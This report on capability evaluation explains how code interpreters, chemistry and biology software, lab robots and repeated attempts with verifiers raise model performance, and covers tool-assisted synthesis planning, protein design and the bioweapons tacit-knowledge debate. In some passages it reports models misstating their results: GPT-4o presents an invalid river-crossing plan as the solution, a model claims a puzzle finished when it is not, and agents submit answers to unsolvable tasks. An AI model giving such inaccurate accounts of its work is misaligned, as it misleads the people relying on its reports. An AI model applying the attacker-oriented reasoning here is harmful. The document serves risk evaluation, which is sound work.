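Two papers from November 2022 introduced this division of labor. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, turned school word problems into short programs for an interpreter to run. It beat PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model that reasoned in text, by 15 percentage points on the GSM8K test. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reported an average gain of around 12% over reasoning in text across eight sets of mathematics and finance questions. The PAL comparison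 changed the model as well as the method, so it doesn't show how much the interpreter contributed. Measuring that requires an ablation, in which the same model answers the same questions with and without the tool.

### The same model with and without an interpreter

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, ran this comparison on seven models, using 1,000 competition mathematics problems for which a judge model had rated Python code as helpful but not sufficient. The table shows the share of correct final answers.

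| Model | Without interpreter | With interpreter | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | +12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | −1.3 |

The average gain was 5.5 points, but most of it came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained 1.3 points on average, and chance may explain the smallest changes. An evaluator therefore can't add the gain measured on one model to another model's text-only score.

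Models also don't always use the tools they are given. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, so GPT-5's score with the interpreter includes many problems that it attempted without running code.

GPT-5, used as a judge, found that the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes with the interpreter but more mistakes in logic and assumptions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues regard this as a fault and tried to correct it in GPT-4.1 by telling the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge then preferred the model's reasoning more often, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored without an interpreter. Evaluators who require a model to show its work as a person would may lose most of the accuracy the tool adds.

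### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave influential examples of models failing when they could answer only in text. They tested *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi, which caused the most argument, has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

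The models had to list every move without running code, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. They handled small stacks well, but their accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and soon reached about zero. Near that point they also started to write out less working, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

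The number of moves grows very quickly. To move *N* disks, a solver moves the *N* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

M(*N*) = 2 × M(*N* − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

Models write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and one move takes about 10 tokens. The Claude and DeepSeek models in Apple's study could write at most 64,000 tokens per answer.

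| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10 million |

A program that lists all the moves needs only a few lines:

```
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
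        print("move disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)

hanoi(15, 1, 3, 2)
```

The third and fifth lines apply the same method to the smaller disks. To solve the puzzle with 20 disks instead of 15, the programmer changes one number.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that Apple had measured the limits of the answer format. An early abstract, which Hugging Face lists as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, said the tests "systematically exceed" the models' output limits. Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 or more disks do exceed them, and Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, point out that Apple tested up to 20. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen later changed the wording to "risk exceeding" and conceded that the models' performance collapses well before the limit.

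Lawsen then suggested that the models were stopping early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This explains answers that break off, but not illegal moves. With ten disks, the models in Apple's study typically made their first illegal move within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves required. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk puzzle and then an illegal one. At move 63 it stated that all the disks had reached the target peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

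A better explanation is that a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long solution. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, in 18.2% of its runs. A model that got each move right 99.3% of the time, with independent errors, would do about as well, because 0.993^255 is about 0.17. With nine disks, which take 511 moves, the same model would succeed only about 3% of the time. Accuracy can therefore collapse from one size to the next even if the model is just as accurate on each move.

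Shojaee and colleagues doubt that random slips are the main cause. They reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it still collapsed at eight disks. But turning off sampling only makes the model choose its most likely next token every time, and that token can still be wrong. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would not predict this.

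The paper's strongest evidence is a test in which the models received the algorithm. They only had to carry out the steps, not find a solution, yet they failed at about the same number of disks as without it. This supports the claim that these models could not reliably follow a long procedure in text.

The critics' strongest evidence comes from asking models to write a program instead of listing the moves. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, but acknowledges running too few trials for a firm figure. In Apple's test, the accuracy of at least one of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had collapsed with about half as many disks. Its failure to list the moves therefore didn't show that it couldn't produce a full solution with an interpreter.

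In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi cases above 12 disks. They explained that they had not allowed tools because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about a model's reasoning. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, even though software can find the answer, because the teacher wants to see whether they understand the method.

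That is a good reason to ban tools when testing reasoning. For a claim that a model can't do a task, it matters much less whether the model recalled the program or invented it, because the program produces the same moves either way. The two sides' best evidence is compatible, since the models tested were bad at executing a long procedure in text but good at writing a program that executes it.

Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that cannot follow steps reliably could write complex code. The Tower of Hanoi program is too familiar to answer this, but their River Crossing puzzle gives some evidence. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple's original test included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and Lawsen pointed out that these have no solution. The revised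 version leaves them out, but models had mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 crossings to solve.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave o4-mini the River Crossing puzzle without tools. It failed every nontrivial case and sometimes called a solvable one "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved every version they tried with two to five pairs, usually by writing a program to search through the possible crossings. These results come from a few conversations, so they don't establish a success rate. Song and colleagues tested models on all four of Apple's puzzles with Python or an external notepad. Reasoning models solved some River Crossing and Blocks World problems that they hadn't solved without tools, but models still failed often on certain puzzles.

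### How an interpreter enlarges what a model can do

Lin and Xu (2025) argue mathematically in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools expand the set of solutions a model can reach. Their first proof uses a hypothetical box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input, and the same string whenever that input is repeated. A model without the box has to guess the string, so it is 2ᵐ times less likely to write the full solution than a model that can query the box. The proof holds, but it covers information that a model could not get by reasoning. An interpreter running a known algorithm is different, because a model could in principle carry out the same steps in text.

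Their second proof deals with this case by setting a limit of *B* tokens. A strategy is *feasible* if the model has some chance of carrying it out within the limit:

cost(prompt + model's text + tool input and output) ≤ *B*

If a model writes out every step of an algorithm, the text gets longer as the problem grows, and eventually it exceeds *B*. A program that implements the algorithm stays about the same length. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, listing the Tower of Hanoi moves in text becomes infeasible at 13 disks, while the program still fits easily.

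The argument assumes that the tool always returns the same output for the same input, and that the text version gets longer as the problem grows but the program does not. It also assumes that the model has a non-zero chance of writing the right program. That chance could be one in a billion, so the proof shows that success is possible but not how often it happens.

The tool's output also has to be short, because it counts toward the limit. If the interpreter sent all 32,767 moves for 15 disks back to the model, they would take about 328,000 tokens. The program would have to save the list to a file and return something brief, such as the number of moves and whether they were all legal.

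The proof compares two ways of running the same algorithm, so it does not show that text-only models can't solve a given problem. For example, a model can't add the numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one in 64,000 tokens, but it can use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and write the answer, 50,000,005,000,000, on one line. The proof also ignores computing time. The program above would work for 64 disks in theory, but at a billion moves per second it would run for more than 580 years.

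Lin and Xu also tested the idea on 512 difficult competition problems, giving each model 256 attempts per problem. Only the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems, and only the text-only model solved another 1.8%. Both models started from Qwen3-8B, but only the one with Python had extra training for this comparison, so the interpreter may not explain the whole difference. The model with Python also led by about 9% on the problems least suited to computation. Lin and Xu found that it sometimes used code to test a guess on examples before working out a proof.

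### Where code execution fails

An interpreter will run a program even if it solves the wrong problem. Khan and colleagues saw this when they moved to a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o correctly rejected trying every crossing as too slow. Instead, it made up a plausible rule, ran it in Python and presented the resulting list of crossings as the solution. The list broke the puzzle's constraints. GPT-4o did not detect the error, which the researchers found with their own simulator.

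o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it wrote a simulation to check the plan, saw it fail and switched to a method that worked. Both models had the same tool, and neither needed to track 40 people in text. They differed in whether they checked the result, a skill that the interpreter does not supply unless the model writes a check and reads what comes back. A model can also write many programs and keep one that passes, but only if its check is sound.

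A program can also return correct results that don't support the model's conclusion. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a program that tests only those values finds no exception. But when *n* is 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found models treating this kind of spot check as a proof. They read 70 solutions that had correct final answers but that their automated measures had flagged as suspicious. In 54.3% of them, code results had replaced necessary reasoning.

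Some failures come from how models use the tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with a code tool tried to calculate without running code and gave a confident wrong answer, while the same model with its reasoning mode off ran the code and got it right. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one model often forgot to print the final value, so the interpreter returned nothing. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found a similar problem with tools for examining images. Across six models and five benchmarks, models often called a tool and then ignored the result, and a minority of runs produced most of the gain in accuracy.

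Training can make a model run code more reliably. Lin and Xu's model with Python ran no code in four of 16 attempts at one hard problem. A variant they trained to run code earlier in its answers ran code in all 16. When a model with an interpreter fails a task, evaluators should therefore check whether it ran any code, and whether the code worked, before counting the failure as a limit on the model.

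For other tasks, a program can't compute the answer until someone has made a judgment. *MuSR* (2023) includes stories about a small team, and the model has to decide who should do which job. The researchers had models write a program that assigned each person a skill level, rated how well each pair worked together and added up the scores. The addition is easy, but the interpreter can't help with the hard part, which is reading the story and deciding that someone who keeps avoiding a task is probably bad at it. Similarly, in a cyberattack, a script can send 10,000 emails and count the replies, but the model still has to work out what would persuade a particular employee to open one.

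### Which test to run with tools

Evaluators should test the sub-skill without tools to understand the model, but they should assess the threat by testing the target capability with tools. Suppose the target capability is exploiting a memory error, and one precursor task is to compute the exact distance between two long memory addresses. Without tools, the model gets most of these subtractions wrong. That result is useful if the model will work without an interpreter or if researchers want to understand how it calculates. But an attacker's agent would subtract the addresses in Python, so the result is almost no evidence that the agent would fail to exploit the error.

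Access to a code interpreter can raise a model's score enough to reverse a decision. On Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' problems, o4-mini scored 45.1% in text and 64.4% with an interpreter. If a developer had set a threshold of 60%, the model would have been below it in the first test and above it in the second. Only the second score measures what someone with an ordinary code tool could get from the model.

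A text-only failure is more informative when a code interpreter wouldn't fix it. If a model keeps choosing the wrong quantity to calculate, or accepts results that are obviously impossible, it may well make the same mistakes with Python. Evaluators can check by giving the model an interpreter and reading the programs it writes. If the programs are wrong in the same way, the model is probably weak at setting up the problem, and the text-only result is better evidence about the target task.

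## Testing with chemistry software and laboratory tools

A code interpreter replaces only the skills that a model can write as code during the task. Specialist programs built by chemists and biologists replace much harder skills, such as predicting the product of a reaction or designing a protein. An agent can run an expert workflow by choosing the right program, preparing its input and reading its output, while the program does the chemistry or biology.

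In 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably convert a molecule's systematic name into its structure. An evaluator might reasonably have chosen this conversion as a precursor task for planning a synthesis, and GPT-4 would have failed it. But an agent built on GPT-4 did not need the skill, because it could use OPSIN, an open-source program that does the conversion exactly.

### Making an insect repellent, step by step

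Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, connected GPT-4 to 18 tools and called the system ChemCrow. At each step, GPT-4 wrote down where the task stood, named a tool and gave its input. The harness ran the tool and added the result to the text, and GPT-4 decided what to do next. In one run, the user asked ChemCrow to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. The work divides roughly as follows:

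1. GPT-4 uses a search tool to find a suitable molecule and settles on DEET, a common repellent.
2. It sends the name to a lookup tool, which returns the structure as a line of text. In this notation, ethanol is `CCO`.
3. Safety tools compare the molecule with lists of controlled chemicals and explosives. ChemCrow stops if the molecule is a controlled chemical.
4. GPT-4 sends the structure to a planning tool. A separate model, trained on chemical reactions, works backward from DEET to simpler ingredients and returns a list of steps.
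5. Another tool turns the steps into commands for RoboRXN, a laboratory robot that IBM operates over the internet. IBM's software returns errors such as "not enough solvent", and a language model corrects the commands until the software accepts them.
6. The tool asks the user for permission and starts the robot.

The robot produced DEET and, in other runs, three known catalysts. GPT-4 picked the tools and passed results between them, but it did not have to work out the reaction or know how to program the robot. In the version published in 2024, Bran and colleagues note that a person with the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time. ChemCrow saved the user from learning to operate the programs, and IBM supplied the laboratory.

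To find out how much the tools helped, Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, and four expert chemists judged the answers. The chemists rated the two systems' reasoning as similar, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. They rated ChemCrow higher for chemical accuracy and task completion. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4.

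GPT-4 did better without tools on a few easy tasks that it could answer from memory, including the synthesis of DEET. The DEET example therefore shows how the tools work together, but not that GPT-4 needed them to plan the synthesis. The tools mattered more for less familiar molecules.

Bran and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and it gave higher grades to the ones written without tools, because they were fluent and looked complete. An evaluator who relied on that grader would have concluded that the tools made the system worse.

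### Coscientist and the supplied shelf

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system called Coscientist, which gave GPT-4 four commands: search the web, run Python, read equipment manuals and run an experiment. The researchers first asked several models for syntheses of seven well-known compounds and scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 3 meant correct chemistry without a step-by-step procedure. Every model without web access got ibuprofen wrong. GPT-4 with web search reached a 3 for ibuprofen and scored 5 in every trial for four other compounds. On two very common compounds, it did worse than some models that answered from memory.

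The researchers then asked Coscientist to carry out two standard reactions with a robot that measures and moves liquids. Coscientist looked up the conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The first version used the wrong name for a command to a heating and shaking device. Coscientist searched the manual and corrected the name, and both reactions then gave the expected products. The device came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized its commands.

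Boiko and colleagues made no decisions during the run, but they moved the plates by hand. They had also supplied a small set of chemicals that included everything the reactions needed. Choosing from that set is much easier than working out what to buy and how to get it. The result shows that Coscientist could design and run the reactions once someone had set up the laboratory.

### Removing one group of tools at a time

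Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have more chemical knowledge and might depend less on the software. *ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that plans syntheses backward, from a target molecule to ingredients a laboratory can buy. Its reaction predictors suggest which simpler molecules could combine to form a given one. Other tools check structures, look up suppliers and score whole routes for feasibility, cost and environmental impact.

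In one recorded run, the language model's first route scored 0.80 and was weakest on cost. The model then tried the same steps in two different orders, which scored 0.74 and 0.62, and a different approach, which scored 0.70. It changed the approach again, found that nobody sold one of the ingredients, and planned how to make that ingredient from two others. This route scored 0.83. The predictors and scoring software supplied the chemical estimates, and the model used them to decide which idea to drop and what to try next.

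Xie and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.8 on 190 target molecules, then removed one group of tools at a time. A route counted as acceptable if it passed an audit, in which a program checked the structures and a language model looked for impossible steps.

| Tools available | First-choice route acceptable | At least one of top ten acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| No reaction predictors | 42.3% | 77.8% |
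| No route scoring | 52.1% | 86.8% |
| No structure tools | 60.5% | 84.2% |

The second row leaves out one target because of a recording error. The full agent's first choice was acceptable for 70.4% of the other 189 targets, so removing the predictors lowered the rate by 28 points. This was the largest drop. The drop from removing the structure tools was not statistically significant.

However, even without the predictors, Opus 4.8 found an acceptable route within ten suggestions for more than three quarters of the targets. Removing the route scoring mostly changed which route came first. An evaluator who judged only the first route would have overestimated how much a user willing to check all ten depends on either tool.

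The harness also made a large difference. Inside ReTRACE, GPT-5.6 Sol's first choice was acceptable for 65.8% of the targets, compared with 32.1% when it wrote routes directly in Codex, a general-purpose agent. The two setups had different computing budgets, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. With GPT-6.2 Astra, ReTRACE reached 97.9%. Xie and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with that model, so its score might fall much less without the predictors than Opus 4.8's did.

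Bran and colleagues' experience with GPT-4 as a grader is a reason to be careful with any audit by a language model. Xie and colleagues checked their audit against a chemist, who agreed on 57 of 59 routes. That is reassuring, but only one chemist reviewed the routes, which covered six targets, and the review was not blind.

A route that passes the audit may still need changes before it works in a laboratory. Chemists made two compounds from ReTRACE's plans, but had to revise both plans. In one, part of a molecule would have reacted when it shouldn't, and a difficult step came too late. The chemists protected the reactive part and moved the difficult step to the beginning. Xie and colleagues present the two successful syntheses as demonstrations, which do not show how often the plans would work without a chemist's help.

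### When the software runs but the answer is wrong

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models with and without tools across a wider range of chemistry. Its benchmark, Crucible Bench, has 1,078 tasks, including designing molecules, planning syntheses, writing robot protocols and identifying compounds from measurements. Agents can use 75 specialist tools, plus Python and a few other general tools.

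Every model scored much lower without tools. The best, GLM-5.3, earned 0.545 of the available credit with them and 0.239 without. Some of this drop was unavoidable because 70 of the tasks require the agent to run experiments or simulations, but for GLM-5.3 these can account for only about 0.03 of the 0.306 difference. The runs without tools also removed Python, so they don't show how much the chemistry software contributed by itself.

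Models that scored higher without tools usually scored higher with them too. One exception was Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had the lowest score without tools (0.129) but scored 0.404 with them, overtaking five other models, some only narrowly. An evaluator who tested the models without tools and investigated only the strongest ones further would have excluded this model first.

Failures with tools still need checking, because the grading method causes some of them. No model scored above 0.31 on the retrosynthesis tasks, where an agent got credit only if one of its ten routes matched the route in a patent. But chemists can usually make a molecule in more than one way. The two DeepSeek models lost more credit for routes that merely differed from the patent than for unusable routes. A low score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot plan a working synthesis.

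Other failures were real mistakes. In one case, a tool reported that a proposed molecule had the wrong formula, and the agent ranked it first anyway. In another, GLM-5.3 considered that an ingredient might disable the catalyst, dismissed the idea and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. Seven design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to say so, but agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. Better software would not have prevented these mistakes, because the agents already had the relevant information and misjudged it.

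But the comparison included no models from Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, or OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 series, so 0.545 is not an upper limit on what current agents can do with chemistry software.

### Operating biological tools

In June 2026, the research organization RAND published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* by Lee, Worland and colleagues, which tested whether agents could do the same with biological software. The study tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first on choosing tools and then on operating them.

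The selection test had 61 questions. In 32 of them, the agent had to name a program suited to a general function, such as generating protein structures. Six of the seven agents answered more than 80% of these correctly when they could choose from a list of 53 programs. On the other 29 questions, which described a specific biological project, scores fell to between roughly 30% and 70%. Part of this drop came from models refusing to answer, which doesn't show that they couldn't. Models that answered nearly every question also did worse, but the questions differed between the two sets, so the project descriptions may not be the only cause.

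In one of the operating tests, the agents had to redesign green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing protein that biologists use as a marker. Each agent received the code for ESM3, a protein-design model. The agent had to find the data for the original protein, decide which parts to keep, have ESM3 fill in the rest and predict the new protein's shape.

The best agents met all the criteria in some attempts but not reliably in every version of the task. Opus 4.7 often submitted a protein of the wrong length because it had overlooked gaps in the data file, and several agents stopped making this kind of mistake once the prompt gave the correct length. Grok 4.3 often assumed that ESM3 would not run on the computer provided, although the instructions said it would, and did a simpler demonstration instead. A user could have corrected either problem in a sentence, so these failures are weak evidence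 of what a person and an agent could do together.

Lee and colleagues did not make the proteins, so nobody knows whether any of them would glow. The researchers were testing whether the agents could operate ESM3. A realistic project would also require filtering many designs and testing the promising ones in a laboratory.

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) also ran some of the agents' work on real equipment. In their liquid-handling task, the agent had to write a program that makes a robot join pieces of DNA by a standard laboratory method. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours and no help from AI, scored an average of 0.20 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs.

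This does not mean that the models were five times better at joining DNA, since some of the experts' errors were in programming. The experts had at least a year's experience in molecular biology, and most could presumably do the procedure by hand, without writing code for the robot. Their failure on the test is therefore weak evidence of what they could do in a laboratory. The result does show that biologists who want to use the robot no longer have to write its code themselves.

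In three laboratory runs, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the program for a robot. A human assistant told the model where each liquid was, sent photographs of the robot and passed back error messages until the program ran without errors. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than in simulation, probably because it had not always checked its work there, while in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors. The runs also relied on a commercial kit and a working robot, and people tested the product afterward.

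### Skill that comes from practice

Most laboratories do not have a robot for every step, so someone has to do the rest by hand. In a trial, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with this manual work. The 153 participants had either mid-2025 models or only the internet to help them. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

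If the groups were about equal in size, these figures correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 7.5 percentage points, so the trial cannot rule out that a model nearly doubles the completion rate. However, it makes a very large gain unlikely for novices using those models under those conditions.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices made large gains on computer-based biology tasks when they had a model. The two results are compatible because a model can write an analysis or correct a plan for its user, but it can only describe how to handle a living culture. Better plans still matter, but if only 6% of people can carry out the laboratory work, even a perfect plan would succeed 6% of the time.

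Researchers disagree about how long the need for *tacit knowledge*, or skill that people learn only through practice, will remain an obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of biological weapons programs, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that such skill is hard to acquire from documents. It develops in teams, as people work beside experienced colleagues and learn from failures. Even well-funded state programs had trouble moving their work to new places and people. If she is right, a model that supplies better instructions would not remove the main obstacle.

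Brent and McKelvey, in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), reply that safety assessments overestimate this obstacle. They argue that people can put much of the supposedly tacit knowledge into words, and that determined people without formal training have completed difficult technical projects from written instructions. Unlike a document, a model can also answer questions as problems come up.

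Hong and colleagues' result fits Ouagrham-Gormley's view better, since a model that could guide novices through the work did not measurably help them finish it. But the trial doesn't show that a lack of hand skills caused the failures. Some participants may have run out of time or not known what to ask. Newer models might coach people better.

The corrections to ReTRACE's plans partly support both sides. The chemists could explain why a reactive part needed protection and why a step should come earlier, so a better model could learn to make those changes. For the second compound, they chose one ingredient from practical experience, and it is less clear whether anyone could have written that knowledge down in advance.

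Laboratory robots complicate the argument because they can replace a manual skill without anyone having to describe or practice it. The robot in ABC-Bench measured the liquids, so its human assistant did not need a steady hand for that step. An evaluator who bases an inability claim on tacit knowledge therefore has to specify which steps people in the threat model would do by hand, and whether they could instead get equipment or a trained helper. A novice working alone might fail at a step that a technician does every day, even if both use the same model.

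## Testing with many attempts and a way to check them

Making many attempts can sometimes replace a skill. A thief who can't pick locks can open a bicycle lock with a three-digit code by trying all 1,000 combinations. He needs enough time and a way to tell when he has found the right code, which in this case is that the lock opens. An agent that nearly always fails can succeed in the same way if it can make many attempts and has a verifier to check them.

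### What a run of failures can rule out

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model can exploit a vulnerability in 0.5% of its attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. An evaluator who ran this model 100 times would see no successes about 61% of the time, and might report that the model cannot exploit the vulnerability.

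The same formula gives the usual 95% upper bound on a model's success rate after 100 failures in a row. The bound is the success rate at which that many straight failures would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 3%. At that rate, a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, so the evaluator's 100 failures can't rule out that an attacker with 100 tries would very probably succeed.

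| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of success in 100 tries at that rate | Chance in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be zero. But to keep an attacker's worst-case chance of success below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make.

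When some runs succeed, evaluators can estimate pass@k directly. If *c* of *N* recorded attempts were correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the record are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula would give 67%, but that method gives estimates that are too low on average. The estimator works only when *k* is no larger than the number of recorded attempts. It also returns zero whenever *c* is zero, so if every attempt fails, evaluators should report the upper bound instead.

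### Attempts that fail together

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts help. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with up to 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6%, while one GPT-4o attempt per bug cost $39 in total and fixed 24%.

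If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, it would have fixed practically all of them within 250 attempts. Instead, it never fixed 44% of them. The average combines bugs that the model fixed often with bugs that it fixed very rarely or never. An evaluator therefore can't expect the first formula to give the right answer for a particular target when using an average success rate.

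The effect depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. Suppose a model's 0.5% success rate is an average over many companies' networks, and it succeeds in 5% of attempts against one network in ten and never against the others. An attacker targeting one particular company has at most a 10% chance of breaking in, however many attempts the model makes. But an attacker who will accept any victim can try 1,000 different networks once each, and the chance of at least one success is again 99.3%.

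In this example, evaluators who test a single network would see 100 failures in a row about 90% of the time, and the 3% bound would apply only to that network. Varying the targets, prompts and tools makes a run of failures more informative than repeating one setup.

### Picking out the attempt that worked

Without a good verifier, a correct attempt can go unnoticed among the wrong ones. If the right answer appears only 10 times in 10,000 attempts, for example, choosing the most common answer will miss it. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct competition mathematics problems and counted how many it answered correctly at least once. The share rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then chose one answer per problem without knowing which was right, either by taking the most common answer or by using another model to score the solutions. The largest improvement with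 these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Counting any correct final answer can also overstate what a model understands. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, got 0.27% of these problems right with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of the answers are short numbers, so lucky guesses probably explain much of the increase. Guessing is much less likely to produce a working program, and every Pythia model Brown and colleagues tried scored zero on competitive programming, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

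A verifier that makes mistakes limits what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose a model writes a working exploit 0.5% of the time, and a test accepts every working exploit but also 1% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the test accepts about 15, and only 5 of those work. Another 9,000 attempts would produce more working exploits, but two thirds of the accepted ones would still be useless. An attacker who can try all 15 on the real target may not mind, but one who gets only one try has a one-in-three chance of picking an exploit that works.

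Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 problems in the programming set, and for 35 of the problems at least some of these solutions failed the tests. Evaluators should check that the verifier accepts a known correct solution before they treat a long run of failures as evidence about the model.

### Search that builds on earlier attempts

Brown and colleagues started every attempt from scratch. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

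1. It selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The database keeps promising programs, including some that differ from the current best, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which Google DeepMind described as the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The language model repeatedly rewrote a program that searches for such methods, rather than deriving the method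 itself, and the evaluator scored each version by how few multiplications its results needed. Such a method is very hard to find but easy to check by multiplying out the terms.

Feedback on partial progress can make a search far faster than independent guessing. If the bicycle lock clicked whenever one digit was right, the thief would need at most 30 tries instead of 1,000. An attacker's agent gets similar feedback when a program crashes in a new place or an error message changes, but not when nothing changes until the whole attack works. Evaluators who calculate pass@k from independent runs will underestimate an agent that can use this feedback.

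### Open problems with a strict verifier

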